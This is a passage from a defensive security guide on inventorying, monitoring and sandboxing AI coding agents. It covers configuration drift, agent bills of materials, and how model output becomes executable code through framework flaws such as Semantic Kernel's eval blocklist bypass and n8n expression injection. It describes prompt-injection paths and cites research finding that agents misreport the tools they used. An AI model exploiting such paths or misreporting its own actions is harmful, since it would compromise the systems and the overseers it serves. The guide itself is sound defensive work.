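This default can easily disable rules without an administrator noticing. Suppose the firm's managed file contains 20 rules that forbid reading certain files. A year later, a colleague uses the console to change how many days laptops keep old sessions. Because the console outranks the file, Claude Code skips the file and all 20 rules stop applying. It shows no warning, although `/status` lists the skipped file. Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to set Claude Code to merge the sources instead.

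Codex would have kept the 20 rules, because it combines central requirements field by field. The two products differ in other ways that affect the record.

| Situation | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Two central sources set different things | Only the higher-ranked source applies, by default | Both apply |
| The program cannot fetch the console's settings | It may start with stored settings or none, unless an administrator has required a fresh copy | It uses a valid stored copy, or starts without the console's requirements |
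| A developer adds a rule that allows a command | The rule joins the central list, unless an administrator has locked it | The most restrictive matching rule wins |
| A repository contains its own settings | They override the user's settings | They override the user's settings, unless the user has marked the project as untrusted |

As the second row shows, a correct policy in the console does not guarantee that a laptop is protected. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* calls the delivery of these requirements "best-effort". OpenAI also distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session and Codex restores at the next start. The record should therefore show whether each central setting is a requirement or a managed default.

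If a developer belongs to two groups in the Codex console, Codex applies the first matching policy and ignores the second, even for settings the first leaves open. A developer in both "engineering" and "contractors" might not be subject to any of the restrictions the firm wrote for contractors.

The effective setting can depend on the folder in which a developer starts the program. OpenAI says Codex looks first in the current folder, then in the folders above it up to the top of the repository, then in the user's own folder and the system folder. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, marking a project as untrusted makes Codex skip that project's settings, hooks and command rules. Codex then ignores hostile rules in an unfamiliar repository, but it would also ignore protective rules that the firm had placed there.

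### Skills in 54 places

Skills have a common file format but no common location. *@SKILLS* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 54 distinct project-level locations across 75 coding agents. Nineteen of the agents share the folder `.agents/skills/`, and the other 56 use 53 different folders. The same agents keep user-level skills in 58 locations.

The researchers took the count from a community installation tool, which needs the location of each agent's folder to work. The count covers only the agents the tool supports. The researchers make a competing system for delivering skills, so evidence of fragmentation supports their case, but anyone can check the number in the tool's published code.

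Checking only the shared folder would miss the project-level locations of 56 agents, so it is better to search repositories and home folders for `SKILL.md`, the file that every skill in this format must contain. The search will return duplicates. The community tool installs one copy of a skill and links to it from each agent's folder, and Stripe, a payments company, publishes the same six skills in a separate folder for each agent. Hashes let the team recognise identical copies and concentrate on those that differ. Where the search finds links, the team should also record the original folder, because an edit there changes the skill for every linked agent.

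Two different skills can also have the same name. Claude Code then selects from the organisation, personal and project skills by order of precedence, and OpenClaw uses its own order, as Xia and colleagues describe. The record should identify which of them the agent loads.

### Collecting the records without copying secrets

A script can collect most of the fields, but copying every settings folder to a central server would also put users' credentials in one place, where they could be stolen together. For example, `~/.claude.json` holds both the user's login session and the list of MCP servers. Settings files can also contain keys in environment variables, and the command that starts an MCP server may include a token.

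The collector should therefore extract named fields on the machine itself and send only those. For an MCP server, it can keep the server's name, the program and the address up to any question mark, and drop the remaining arguments and the request headers. For a credential, it needs the name, scope and storage location. It shouldn't send a hash of the secret either. Someone who obtains the hash of a weak password can hash millions of guesses until one matches, and routine password changes would change the hash and look like drift.

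Next, the collector has to normalise the records, putting them into one form so that trivial differences disappear. It replaces each user's home folder with a placeholder, removes comments and spacing, and fills in the product's default where a setting is absent. It can sort lists whose order has no effect, but it must preserve the order of lists where the first match applies, as with the group policies in the Codex console.

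Translating settings into common field names can hide differences between agents. Claude Code and Codex both let an administrator stop the agent from reading certain files, and both rules could go into a field called "forbidden files". But on Windows, the central Codex rule applies to the agent's file tools and not to programs that the agent starts in the shell. The collector should keep the original rule and the operating system beside the common name.

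It can then hash each part of the record separately, so the team can see which part changed. For a skill, it hashes every file in the folder, sorts the results by file path and hashes that list, so the final hash covers scripts as well as instructions. For a hook, it hashes the script along with the setting, because the script can change while the setting stays the same. Codex, for example, enforces the hook settings in a firm's requirements but leaves the firm to distribute the scripts.

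A remote MCP server runs code that the firm cannot hash. The collector can hash the tool descriptions that the server sends, but the supplier could change what a tool does without changing its description.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a difference between an agent's approved configuration and the one now in use. OpenAI advises administrators to compare local files with the central policy periodically to find drift. A fuller check consists of three comparisons. Comparing the approved record with the declared configuration reveals edits. Comparing the declared configuration with the effective settings reveals central rules that the product skipped or dropped. Comparing the effective settings with observed behaviour reveals actions that the settings should have prevented.

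The comparison should also show whether a change widens the agent's authority. For allowed commands, authority widens when the current list contains a command that the approved list doesn't. For forbidden files, it widens when an entry on the approved list is missing from the current one. Access levels need a ranking. Bhardwaj ranks them as "none", "read", "write" and "administer", which would also work for credential scopes. A person has to judge changes that don't clearly widen or narrow the agent's authority, such as a new model or a rewritten instruction file.

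Claude Code reloads most settings while a session is running, so a check at start-up would miss later edits. It can run a hook whenever a settings file changes, and the team could use that hook to collect the configuration again. For products without such a hook, daily collection is a reasonable minimum.

Automatic updates will produce many differences on the same day, and people will probably start ignoring the alerts if there are too many. The team can reduce the number of alerts by approving a range of versions, provided that it checks new releases for changes in how the agent reads settings.

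### The record for workflow B

The table shows a completed record for the agent that repairs failing tests at the example firm. Every detail is invented.

| Field | Approved entry (invented) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of build engineering; the deputy is the senior build engineer | Declared |
| Purpose | Repair failing tests and save each repair as a patch for a person to review | Declared |
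| Product and version | Claude Code 2.1.290 | Effective |
| Model | One Claude model, fixed by version | Effective |
| Instructions | `CLAUDE.md` in the repository, hash 7c1e… | Effective |
| Tools and MCP servers | File reading, file editing and shell; no MCP servers | Effective |
| Skills | "test-repair", written by the build team, hash 90ab… | Effective |
| Hooks | None | Effective |
| Identity | The build server's service account | Observed |
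| Credential scopes | Pipeline token: read one repository. Model key: model calls only | Declared |
| Data reached | Source code and test output, including text from outside contributors. Other pipeline secrets: unknown | Observed in part |
| Execution location | The controlling program and the generated code both run on the build server | Observed |
| Sandbox settings | None | Effective |
| Approval rules | File edits and the test command run without asking; the product refuses other commands | Effective |
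| Log location | The build log, kept for 90 days | Observed |
| Review date | Approved 1 September 2026; next due 1 March 2027 | Declared |

The record already shows two problems. The generated code has no sandbox, and nobody knows which other secrets it could read. The read-only token is the most reassuring entry because the agent cannot use it to change the repository, so a separate pipeline step submits each patch for review using a different token.

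Suppose that step keeps failing, and an engineer lets the agent submit patches directly by changing one line in the pipeline's settings from `contents: read` to `contents: write`. The product, model, instructions, skills and approval rules stay the same. Neither a check of Claude Code's own settings files nor a list of the software packages on the server would show the change.

The collector reads the pipeline's settings as well, because the credential scope comes from there. After normalisation, the comparison reports a single difference:

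```
credential_scopes.pipeline_token.repository
  approved: read
  current:  write
  effect:   wider authority
```

The firm requires a new approval for wider authority, so the pipeline blocks the change until somebody reviews it. The reviewer can see from the same record that the agent reads text from outside contributors. With the old token, the worst a successful prompt injection could do to the repository was produce a bad patch for a person to reject. Injected text could now lead the agent to alter the repository itself, unless the repository has other protections.

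The comparison must run somewhere that the engineer's change cannot affect it. The firm should keep the approved record and the comparison script in a separate repository from the pipeline's settings, with different owners. Otherwise, one proposed change could alter all three. The collector should also query the code-hosting service for the token's permissions, because an administrator could widen them there without changing a file.

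### Proposed bills of materials for agents

A firm can use a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components, instead of designing its own format. Software suppliers already use them to list packages and licences. Researchers have proposed several versions for agents, and three of them record quite different things.

| Proposal | What one document describes | Main contents | Evaluation |
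|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRiskBOM | One version of a deployed agent | Owner, model, prompt hashes, tools, memory, autonomy, approvals, credentials, logs | Records for 13 open-source agents and 33 planted changes |
| Agent Skill Bill of Materials | The skills an agent depends on | Skills, in the existing CycloneDX format for software | A test of the accompanying scanner on 540 skills |
| Runtime Skill-BOM | One run of an agent | Skill versions, which ones the agent saw and loaded, permission decisions | A design drawn from existing systems and papers, with no complete implementation |

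AgentRiskBOM is closest to the record described above. Dutta and Moharir made up to three random changes to each of their 13 records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging. Their program found all 33 changes and classified each one correctly. This is good evidence that the comparison works, but they made the changes directly in the records. In a real firm, an engineer changes a pipeline file, and the program can find the change only if something copies it into the record. Dutta and Moharir accept that the format depends on accurate declarations.

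The AgentRiskBOM paper also reports that its format covers 14 of 16 kinds of information, compared with 1 for an ordinary software bill of materials. This comparison is less informative because the format's developers chose the 16 kinds, and most of them are fields in the format. Two formulas for scoring risk ranked the 13 agents in a similar order (a correlation of 0.73) but assigned the same risk label to only 46% of them. The scores could help a team decide which agent to review first, but they are too unstable to use for deciding which agents to approve.

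The Agent Skill Bill of Materials addresses the narrower problem of knowing where skills came from. Bhardwaj cites Koi Security, a security company, which counted 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed in OpenClaw's marketplace. A firm with a list of its installed skills could check within minutes whether it had any of the malicious ones. Bhardwaj's software, SkillFortify, produces this list and a lock file, which fixes the version of each skill and stores the result of a security analysis.

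In the test, SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills and achieved an F1 score of 96.15%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malicious skills found). With precision at 100%, that score implies recall of about 92.6%, so SkillFortify missed 20 of the 270 malicious skills. These figures measure the scanner's accuracy, not whether the bill of materials is complete.

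Neither document records which skills an agent used on a particular day. After an incident, investigators would want to know which version of a skill the agent loaded and what the product permitted at the time. The runtime Skill-BOM would record both, though a record that an agent loaded a skill doesn't prove that the agent followed it. Xia and colleagues present the Skill-BOM as a synthesis of features that exist separately. They rated eight agent systems against nine responsibilities and found 15 cases where a system met a responsibility only partly or could not be shown to meet it. Fourteen of the 15 concerned recording and verifying how agents use skills, or revising skills afterwards. One researcher assigned all the ratings, mainly from the developers' documentation, so a second rater might reach a different count.

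Standardisation is still at an early stage. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) offers another agent bill of materials, with a program that checks whether a document follows the format. Dutta and Moharir suggest making AgentRiskBOM an extension that refers to existing bills of materials for packages and models. That would avoid duplication, but it would not settle how to rank an agent's autonomy, how to identify the same tool across products or which files a skill's hash should cover. For now, the example firm would do better to keep its own plain fields and export them to a standard format once one is established.

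### Commercial registries

Amazon, Microsoft and Okta offer their customers registries that list agents. Their main advantage over a bill of materials is that they can fill in some entries automatically. Coverage therefore depends on what each provider's systems can observe. Okta's inventory of hosted platforms suits workflow D if it includes the firm's vendors. Workflow B runs on the firm's own build server, so it would probably appear only if someone entered it manually.

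A list of supported platforms doesn't show how much a registry records about each agent. An identity product will probably cover accounts and credential scopes well, but be weaker on instruction files, skills and where generated code runs. Before buying a registry, the firm can try to fill in the 16 fields of its completed workflow B record using only the registry's export. It should also ask whether each entry comes from a form the owner completed, the settings in force or logs. The vendors' current documentation should show which fields a registry records, but a trial with one real agent is more reliable. The firm's own collector will have to supply any fields that remain empty.

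## Tracing where model output becomes running code

According to the record for workflow B, the product blocks every command except the one that runs the tests. But the agent can also edit the test files, and the test command runs whatever they contain, so the model can run almost any program it can write into a test. This is an execution path, a route by which text that a model produced or influenced ends up running as code. The security team needs a list of these paths before it can decide what to isolate.

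Some code execution is intended, as with the sandboxed Python tool in workflow C. Unintended execution happens when a framework or product runs model-influenced text as code where its designers expected a search term, a title or a file name. Designers don't sandbox text they don't expect to run, so this code may run inside the controlling program, with access to its credentials.

### A procedure for listing the paths

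1. List every tool the model can call, including those from MCP servers and skills. Take the list from the request that the controlling program sends to the model, because a framework may offer tools that nobody meant to include.
2. For each tool, list the parameters that the model fills in. Treat every value as if an attacker had written it.
3. Follow each value through the code until it ends as plain data or reaches one of the stops in the table below.
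4. At each stop, write down what runs, on which machine, under which account, and whether the designers intended it.
5. If a tool saves the value or returns it to the model, carry on to the next component that reads it.
6. Go back to each stop and check who else can send it text without going through the model.

| Stop | When text becomes code |
|---|---|
| Interpreter | The tool passes the text to Python, JavaScript or another language to evaluate |
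| Shell | The tool joins the text into a command line |
| Package installer | The text names a package, and the installer runs that package's scripts |
| Template engine | The text becomes part of the template instead of filling a gap in it |
| Database | The text becomes part of a query, or a program turns stored data back into live objects |
| MCP server process | The text decides which command starts the server, or reaches another stop inside it |
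| Build job | The agent writes a test, a build script or a list of packages that the job uses |

Suppose the chart tool in workflow C has two parameters, `code` and `title`. The code goes to a Python process in the sandbox, as the engineers intended. The title goes to the application server, where a template engine puts it at the top of a report. If the title only fills a gap in a fixed template, the engine inserts it as text and doesn't execute it. But if the server joins the title to the template before the engine processes it, the engine will also execute any template instructions in the title. Those instructions would run on the application server, which is outside the sandbox and holds files from many customers.

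For a local MCP server, the team should continue the trace into the server's code. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) treats model output as a new source of untrusted input that can trigger old flaws such as command injection and SQL injection. The team usually can't inspect a remote server's code, so it has to mark that path "unknown" from the server onwards.

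### Flaws in agent frameworks

In May, Microsoft (2026) published research on two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source agent framework. The researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework inserted that value into a line of Python and evaluated the line to filter the hotel records, so a value that contained Python could run as code. A single prompt was enough to start a program on the machine running the agent.

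Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen this risk, so the framework checked each line against a list of forbidden names. The researchers got around the check by using names that weren't on the list. The repaired version relies mainly on allowing only a small set of harmless operations. The flaw affected agents that used the framework's in-memory store with its default filter, and an attacker also needed a way to influence the agent's input.

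The second flaw was in the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, which can run generated Python in a cloud sandbox. A helper function copies files from the sandbox to the host. A developer had accidentally labelled this function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where on the host to save a file. A file saved in certain folders would run when the user next signed in. The sandbox worked as designed, but the tool let files out of it. Microsoft removed the function from the model's tools and added a check on the destination folder.

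Microsoft concludes that developers must treat any tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled, which is the reason for the procedure's second step. The demonstrations show that the paths existed, but not how many deployed agents were exposed.

Changing frameworks would probably not solve the problem. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, built the same application in two frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and ran the same attacks on both. Most of the weaknesses came from the application's design, configuration and the way it connected its tools, rather than from the framework.

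The command that starts an MCP server can also be an execution path. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a flaw in development builds of AutoGen Studio, an interface for trying out AutoGen agents. The program accepted a start command from a web request and ran it without checking the sender or the command. If an agent on the same machine opened a hostile web page, the page could send that request and start any program. The developers fixed the flaw before publishing a package containing it, so it affected only people who had built the program from its development source. Microsoft advises developers to keep a list of the programs allowed to start as MCP servers.

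Data in an agent's database can become running code, but reviewers might stop tracing there because it looks like storage. LangGraph, a framework related to LangChain, saves an agent's state after each step so that the agent can resume later. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes two flaws that together let an attacker run commands on the server. One let text in a search of saved states alter the database query, and the other let code run while the program turned stored data back into Python objects. The attack required a self-hosted application that kept its states in SQLite, a small database, and let users supply the search filter.

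In some products, an attacker could reach the tools without the model running. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) reports that products from all three companies accepted data in the form of a model's tool request without checking that a model had produced it. The attacker needed a valid login on Amazon's service and code already running in the sandbox on Vercel's. All three companies have issued repairs, but Strands, Amazon's open-source agent library, still had a similar shortcut on 5 August 2026. The shortcut is dangerous only if an application lets untrusted callers submit structured messages or alter the stored conversation. Filters on the model's input and output cannot stop such an attack, so the sixth step is to look for other callers of the tools.

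### Expressions in no-code tools

No-code tools let users put small formulas, called expressions, into form fields, for example to insert a customer's name into an email. Reviewers may overlook them because they look like settings. In n8n, a workflow automation product, expressions are JavaScript that the server runs. Users can also write longer programs in a step called the Code node. Since version 2.0, n8n has by default run those programs in separate processes that block attempts to evaluate text as code, but the change did not cover expressions in ordinary fields. According to n8n's *Expression engine*, the server evaluated expressions without isolation by default until version 2.35.0 (or 1.123.73 in the 1.x series).

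Attackers have exploited this. Rapid7, a security company, describes a December 2025 flaw that let a logged-in user write an expression that ran with the n8n server's permissions. In March 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws (Paganini, *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in n8n to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, 2026). n8n's *Security Advisory* announced fixes for further variants. In July, GitLab's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026) recorded another way past the filter meant to remove dangerous expressions, and in September Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) recorded another flaw in the same engine.

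The filter failed repeatedly, much as the list of forbidden names did in Semantic Kernel. Isolation is a more promising fix because it doesn't depend on recognising every dangerous expression. A firm that hosts n8n should install at least the September fixes (version 1.123.76, 2.37.7 or 2.38.2) and check that `N8N_EXPRESSION_ENGINE` isn't set to `legacy`, which turns the isolation off.

The December and July flaws required an account that could create or edit workflows. An agent with that permission could write the expression itself if it followed an injected instruction. OSV's *GHSA-75g8-rv7v-32f7* (2026) describes another flaw that required no account. n8n could evaluate text from a public web form, such as a customer's name, as an expression if a later form displayed the text in a field starting with an equals sign. That arrangement was unlikely, and an attacker needed a second flaw to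 run commands on the server.

Langflow, a product for building agent workflows, had a more direct flaw. *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one of Langflow's public addresses accepted Python from anyone and ran it without a sandbox. Version 1.9.0 fixed this, but *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (ThaiCERT, 2026) describes another exploited flaw in versions up to 1.10.0, so a firm that upgraded to 1.9.0 in March and did not upgrade again was still vulnerable in August.

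| Product | Flaw | Affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel, Python | CVE-2026-26030 | Before 1.39.4, with the in-memory store's filter | 1.39.4 |
| Semantic Kernel, .NET | CVE-2026-25592 | Before 1.71.0 | 1.71.0 |
| AutoGen Studio | Start command for MCP servers | Some development builds, no published package | Development source from commit b047730 |
| LangGraph with SQLite | CVE-2025-67644 and CVE-2026-28277 | Self-hosted, with a search filter that users supply | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 and langgraph 1.0.10 |
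| n8n | CVE-2025-68613 | From 0.211.0 until the repair | 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0 |
| n8n | CVE-2026-65591 | Before 1.123.64; 2.x before 2.29.8; 2.30.0 | 1.123.64, 2.29.8 and 2.30.1 |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 | Before 1.9.0 | 1.9.0 |

In workflow D, the vendors run the expressions on their own servers. The firm cannot patch those servers, so it should ask each vendor where the expressions run and what isolates them.

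### Package installation scripts

To finish a task, an agent may install a package, such as a Python library for drawing charts. The model supplies only the package's name, but the installer may run scripts that the package's author wrote. npm, the JavaScript installer, can run them before and after installation, depending on its version and settings. pip, the Python installer, may run build code if the package arrives as source code instead of a prebuilt file. An approval rule that allows `npm install` with any package name therefore allows anyone who can publish a package to have their code run. The model can also get a name wrong, and an attacker may have registered the wrong name.

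The `--ignore-scripts` option in npm and `--only-binary=:all:` in pip turn off much of this, but the package's code still runs when a program imports it. For each installer, the team should record who can choose the package, where the installer downloads it from, and which credentials it can access during installation.

### What a search of the source code misses

A team could search its repositories for calls that run code, such as `eval()` and `subprocess.run()` in Python. This takes minutes and is worth doing, but it would miss many of the paths described above.

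| Path | Why a search of the firm's own code may miss it |
|---|---|
| Hotel search in Semantic Kernel | The call to `eval()` is in the framework |
| File copy in Semantic Kernel | The tool writes a file and calls no interpreter |
| Expression in n8n | The expression is in n8n's database |
| Package script | The script arrives during installation |
| Remote MCP server | The supplier has the code |
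| Test command in workflow B | The command is fixed, and the model's text is in the test file |

The search will also return harmless calls that no model output can reach. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) argues that an analysis has to establish how information from the agent reaches an operation, and in what security context the operation runs. Its program for doing this, AgentSecGraph, took 50.8 minutes to analyse 67 agent repositories. That is fast enough for regular scanning, but it doesn't show that the program finds every path.

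*Agent Audit* (2026) presents a scanner that recognises 12 ways of marking a Python function as a tool and follows the tool's parameters to dangerous calls. It follows them only within a single function, so it can lose track of a command that the tool passes to a helper function. The scanner also assigns much lower confidence to a finding if the code checks the value's type, even though a valid string can still contain a hostile command.

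*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) points out that some of the facts an audit needs are not in the source code. For example, an agent might read an email with one tool and run a command with another, but no line of code connects the two tools. The model connects them while the agent is running.

Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, tested this kind of connection. Across 2,579 runs with four models, 31.9% of their attacks succeeded. Checking the tools' descriptions and parameters detected four kinds of developer mistake reasonably well, with an F1 score of 0.727. But this check could not show when one tool's output flowed into another or when text in an image steered a tool, so the researchers needed a trace of the run to detect those cases. They also found the agent's own account of a run unreliable, because the agent can leave out or misname the tools it used.

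The team should also run each workflow in a test copy. It can put a harmless, unusual word into every input and look for that word in the commands, files and database queries that the workflow produces. This reveals only the paths that the test happened to use, so the team still needs to read the code.

### Ranking the paths

The firm will probably find more paths than it can isolate at once. Three questions give a workable order:

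1. Can untrusted text influence the code?
2. Can the code reach sensitive data or systems?
3. Can it send data out or make lasting changes?

A path with three "yes" answers ranks high, one with two ranks medium, and the rest rank low. "Unknown" counts as "yes", and a "no" based only on settings is provisional until someone tests it. Code from a public package counts as untrusted text. A workflow gets the rank of its highest-ranked path. If two workflows have the same rank, the one with weaker existing limits comes first.

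The ranking rule draws on *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which identifies three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and external communication. Willison advises users to avoid combining all three, because filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks still let some through. The rule applies the same reasoning to the code on each path, and also counts lasting changes, since code that deletes a database does serious harm without sending anything out.

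| Order | Workflow (invented answers) | Untrusted text? | Sensitive data or systems? | Sends data out or makes lasting changes? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B. Test repair in the build pipeline | Yes: text from outside contributors | Yes: source code; other secrets unknown | Yes: open internet access | High |
| 2 | A. Coding agents on laptops | Yes: repositories, web pages and packages | Yes: source code, login keys and the office network | Yes: open internet access and changes to code | High |
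| 3 | D. No-code and sales agents | Yes: incoming email and web forms | Yes: customer records | Yes: outgoing email | High |
| 4 | E. Agent service on Kubernetes | No: staff requests and reviewed packages only | Yes: internal services | Yes: changes to internal records | Medium |
| 5 | C. Python on customer files | Yes: the customer's file | Yes: the customer's file | No: no network, and the sandbox is deleted after each request | Medium |

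Workflow B comes first because it runs unattended and has no sandbox. Its read-only token doesn't stop generated code from reading other secrets on the server and sending them out. A laptop may hold more valuable keys, but workflow A runs with a developer present and, on some laptops, in a sandbox.

The firm cannot choose how the vendors in workflow D isolate code. Even if their products ran no code, the agents could still use their ordinary tools to read outside messages, open customer records and send email, which is the combination Willison warns about. Requiring a person to approve each outgoing email would therefore protect D more than a better sandbox would.

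Workflow C ranks last of the five, even though it runs generated programs on files from strangers, because its sandbox holds one customer's file and has no way to send it elsewhere. This ranking is provisional because it is based on the sandbox's settings, and it assumes that the chart title only fills a placeholder in the template. If the title could become part of the template itself, model output could run as code on the application server, and C would rank high.

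Workflow E's rank depends on who writes the text it reads. If an engineer connected it to the customer support inbox, all three answers would be yes, and the workflow would need a stronger boundary between the code and the host. The firm should therefore rank a workflow again whenever its record shows a new input, tool or credential.

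## Choosing the isolation boundary

With the order of work set by the ranking, the firm has to decide what kind of sandbox to put around the code in each workflow. The main options are extra restrictions on an ordinary process, a container, a user-space kernel, a microVM, and a language runtime such as WebAssembly. They differ in which software handles the code's requests, and therefore in how much of the host an attacker could reach through a bug.

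### How each boundary handles a request to open a file

Suppose the chart script in workflow C opens `orders.csv`, which it needs, and then follows an injected instruction and tries to open `/srv/app/keys.env`, a file of passwords on the host. Without a sandbox, the host's kernel may well open both files.

An operating system can restrict one process more tightly than the rest of the user's account. On Linux, the controlling program can use the Landlock feature to give the kernel a list of permitted folders before the script starts. The script cannot remove this restriction. If it tries to open `keys.env`, the kernel checks the path against the list and returns "permission denied". Seccomp, another Linux feature, filters system calls by type. It can block calls that a chart script never needs, but it cannot distinguish `orders.csv` from `keys.env`, because the call contains only the memory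 address of the file's name. On a Mac, the kernel enforces Seatbelt rules about access to files and other resources.

When code in a container tries to open `keys.env`, the host's kernel looks up the path in the container's own view of the files. The engineers copied `orders.csv` into that view but not `keys.env`, so the kernel returns a "no such file" error.

A user-space kernel is a program that answers most of a sandbox's system calls in place of the host's kernel. The best-known example is Google's gVisor. When the script requests `keys.env`, gVisor looks for the path among the sandbox's files and doesn't find it. If gVisor needs data from the real disk to read `orders.csv`, it makes its own calls to the host's kernel from a small permitted set.

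A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Hardware virtualisation, a processor feature that keeps the memory of several kernels apart, separates the microVM from the host. Amazon's Firecracker runs microVMs, and Kata Containers puts containers inside lightweight virtual machines. The microVM's kernel looks for both files on a virtual disk that doesn't contain `keys.env`. The host receives only requests to read numbered blocks of that disk.

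WebAssembly is an instruction format that a runtime program executes. The code cannot make system calls. It can call only the functions that the host program explicitly grants it (tianpan.co, 2026). If the engineers supply a function for opening files in one folder, the runtime checks that the path lies in that folder before opening the file for the code.

| Boundary | What enforces the limit | What the code still shares with the host | A flaw that would defeat it |
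|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The host's kernel | The kernel, and every file and service that the rules allow | A kernel bug, or a rule that allows too much |
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel, and any connected folder | A kernel bug, or a container with too many privileges |
| User-space kernel | gVisor, which the host's kernel restricts in turn | The host's kernel, through far fewer calls | A bug in gVisor, usually combined with one in the host's kernel |
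| MicroVM | The processor and the program that runs the virtual machine | The processor and a few virtual devices | A bug in that program, in the host's virtualisation code or in the processor |
| WebAssembly | The runtime | The process in which the runtime executes | A bug in the runtime or in a function it supplies |

shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* explains why sharing a kernel matters. Containers on one host share the kernel's network code, file caches and memory management, so a bug in the way the kernel reads a malformed network packet affects all of them. gVisor and microVMs move most of this code into the sandbox and leave only a simple interface to the host.

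No boundary protects the files inside the sandbox. All five let the script read and alter `orders.csv`, because the chart needs it.

### Two designs for laptops

Developers use a laptop sandbox all day, so speed and convenience matter as well as strong isolation. Sandlock restricts ordinary Linux processes, while SideKernel puts a coding agent in a microVM on a Mac.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a program that confines single commands and needs no administrator rights. Before a command starts, Sandlock converts every rule it can decide in advance into Landlock and seccomp rules. When a rule depends on what the command does later, such as which address it contacts, the kernel pauses the system call and refers it to a supervisor process outside the sandbox.

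Pausing a call is risky because another part of the same program could replace an address in the command's memory after the supervisor has read and approved it but before the kernel uses it. Sandlock avoids this by copying the address, checking the copy and making the connection itself. It leaves rules about file paths to Landlock, which doesn't have this gap. If Sandlock cannot enforce a rule safely, it denies the call. It can also hold back a command's changes to files until somebody accepts or discards them.

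Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 workstation with 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. All ten checks, such as reading a forbidden folder or exceeding a memory limit, produced the result the policy required. Redis, a database, handled about 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the noise. In a Docker container, it reached about 76% of its unrestricted speed. Python, Node, `make` and `pytest` ran without modification once they were given access to their temporary folders.

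The ten checks confirm that ordinary forbidden actions fail, but they don't include an attack on Sandlock or the kernel. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock doesn't protect against kernel bugs, and they recommend a microVM when mutually hostile customers share a machine. Sandlock's memory limit may also fail against a program designed to exhaust the kernel's memory. Linux control groups provide stronger protection against such a program. Sandlock won't start on a kernel older than Linux 6.12.

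*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) takes the other approach. When a developer types `sidekernel` in a project folder, the program starts a new microVM with a small Linux kernel, Ubuntu files and Claude Code. It uses the virtualisation software built into macOS. The program automatically shares the project folder with the microVM, so the agent can edit or destroy the project but has no direct access to the rest of the laptop's files.

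Prasakis designed SideKernel after an informal survey of 80 people. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38%) currently used a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never tried one. Of those 35, 21 had never considered it. Current and former users complained most often about setting up the network, reinstalling their tools and settings, and sharing files. A third of the 68 worked in security, so sandbox use is probably lower among developers generally.

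Prasakis, SideKernel's developer, wrote and scored 23 tests of whether a sandbox had a particular feature, such as keeping installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a microVM product, each passed 19. SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. The tests measure convenience, not resistance to attack. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security, and it lacks central management and logs, so the example firm shouldn't deploy it yet. The tests still give the firm a useful list of features to look for in a more mature product.

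A microVM on a Mac runs Linux, so it cannot test a native Mac application. Developers who build such applications need a Seatbelt sandbox or a separate Mac. Prasakis accepts that Seatbelt may protect well enough for some uses but did not compare it with SideKernel.

### Start-up time, memory and speed

These start-up figures come from different machines and stop the clock at different points, so they indicate scale and don't support a ranking.

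| Boundary | Start-up time | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 6 ms in total, 5 ms of it added by Sandlock | One short command, median of 20 runs, on the Ryzen workstation | Wang and Zheng |
| Docker container | About 44 times as long as Sandlock, or roughly a quarter of a second | The same command and workstation | Wang and Zheng |
| Firecracker microVM | Under 125 ms | An i3.metal server at Amazon, default size of microVM | AWS |
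| E2B, a hosted service that uses Firecracker | Under 200 ms | Not stated | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| WebAssembly | Under 1 ms, but considerably longer for Python | Not stated | tianpan.co |

The Firecracker figure comes from AWS. It covers the time until the first program starts inside the microVM, but not the time to start Python. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which presents a system that runs each job in its own Firecracker microVM, puts the boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Wang and Zheng also list about 200 ms for gVisor, but they benchmarked only Sandlock, Docker and an unrestricted process.

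Loading packages can take far longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container whose image included the Python libraries pandas, PyTorch and NLTK. With no copy of the image on the host and a connection of 1 gigabit per second, the container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the libraries. A sandbox restored from a snapshot (a saved copy of a running sandbox's memory) with one of the libraries already loaded was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

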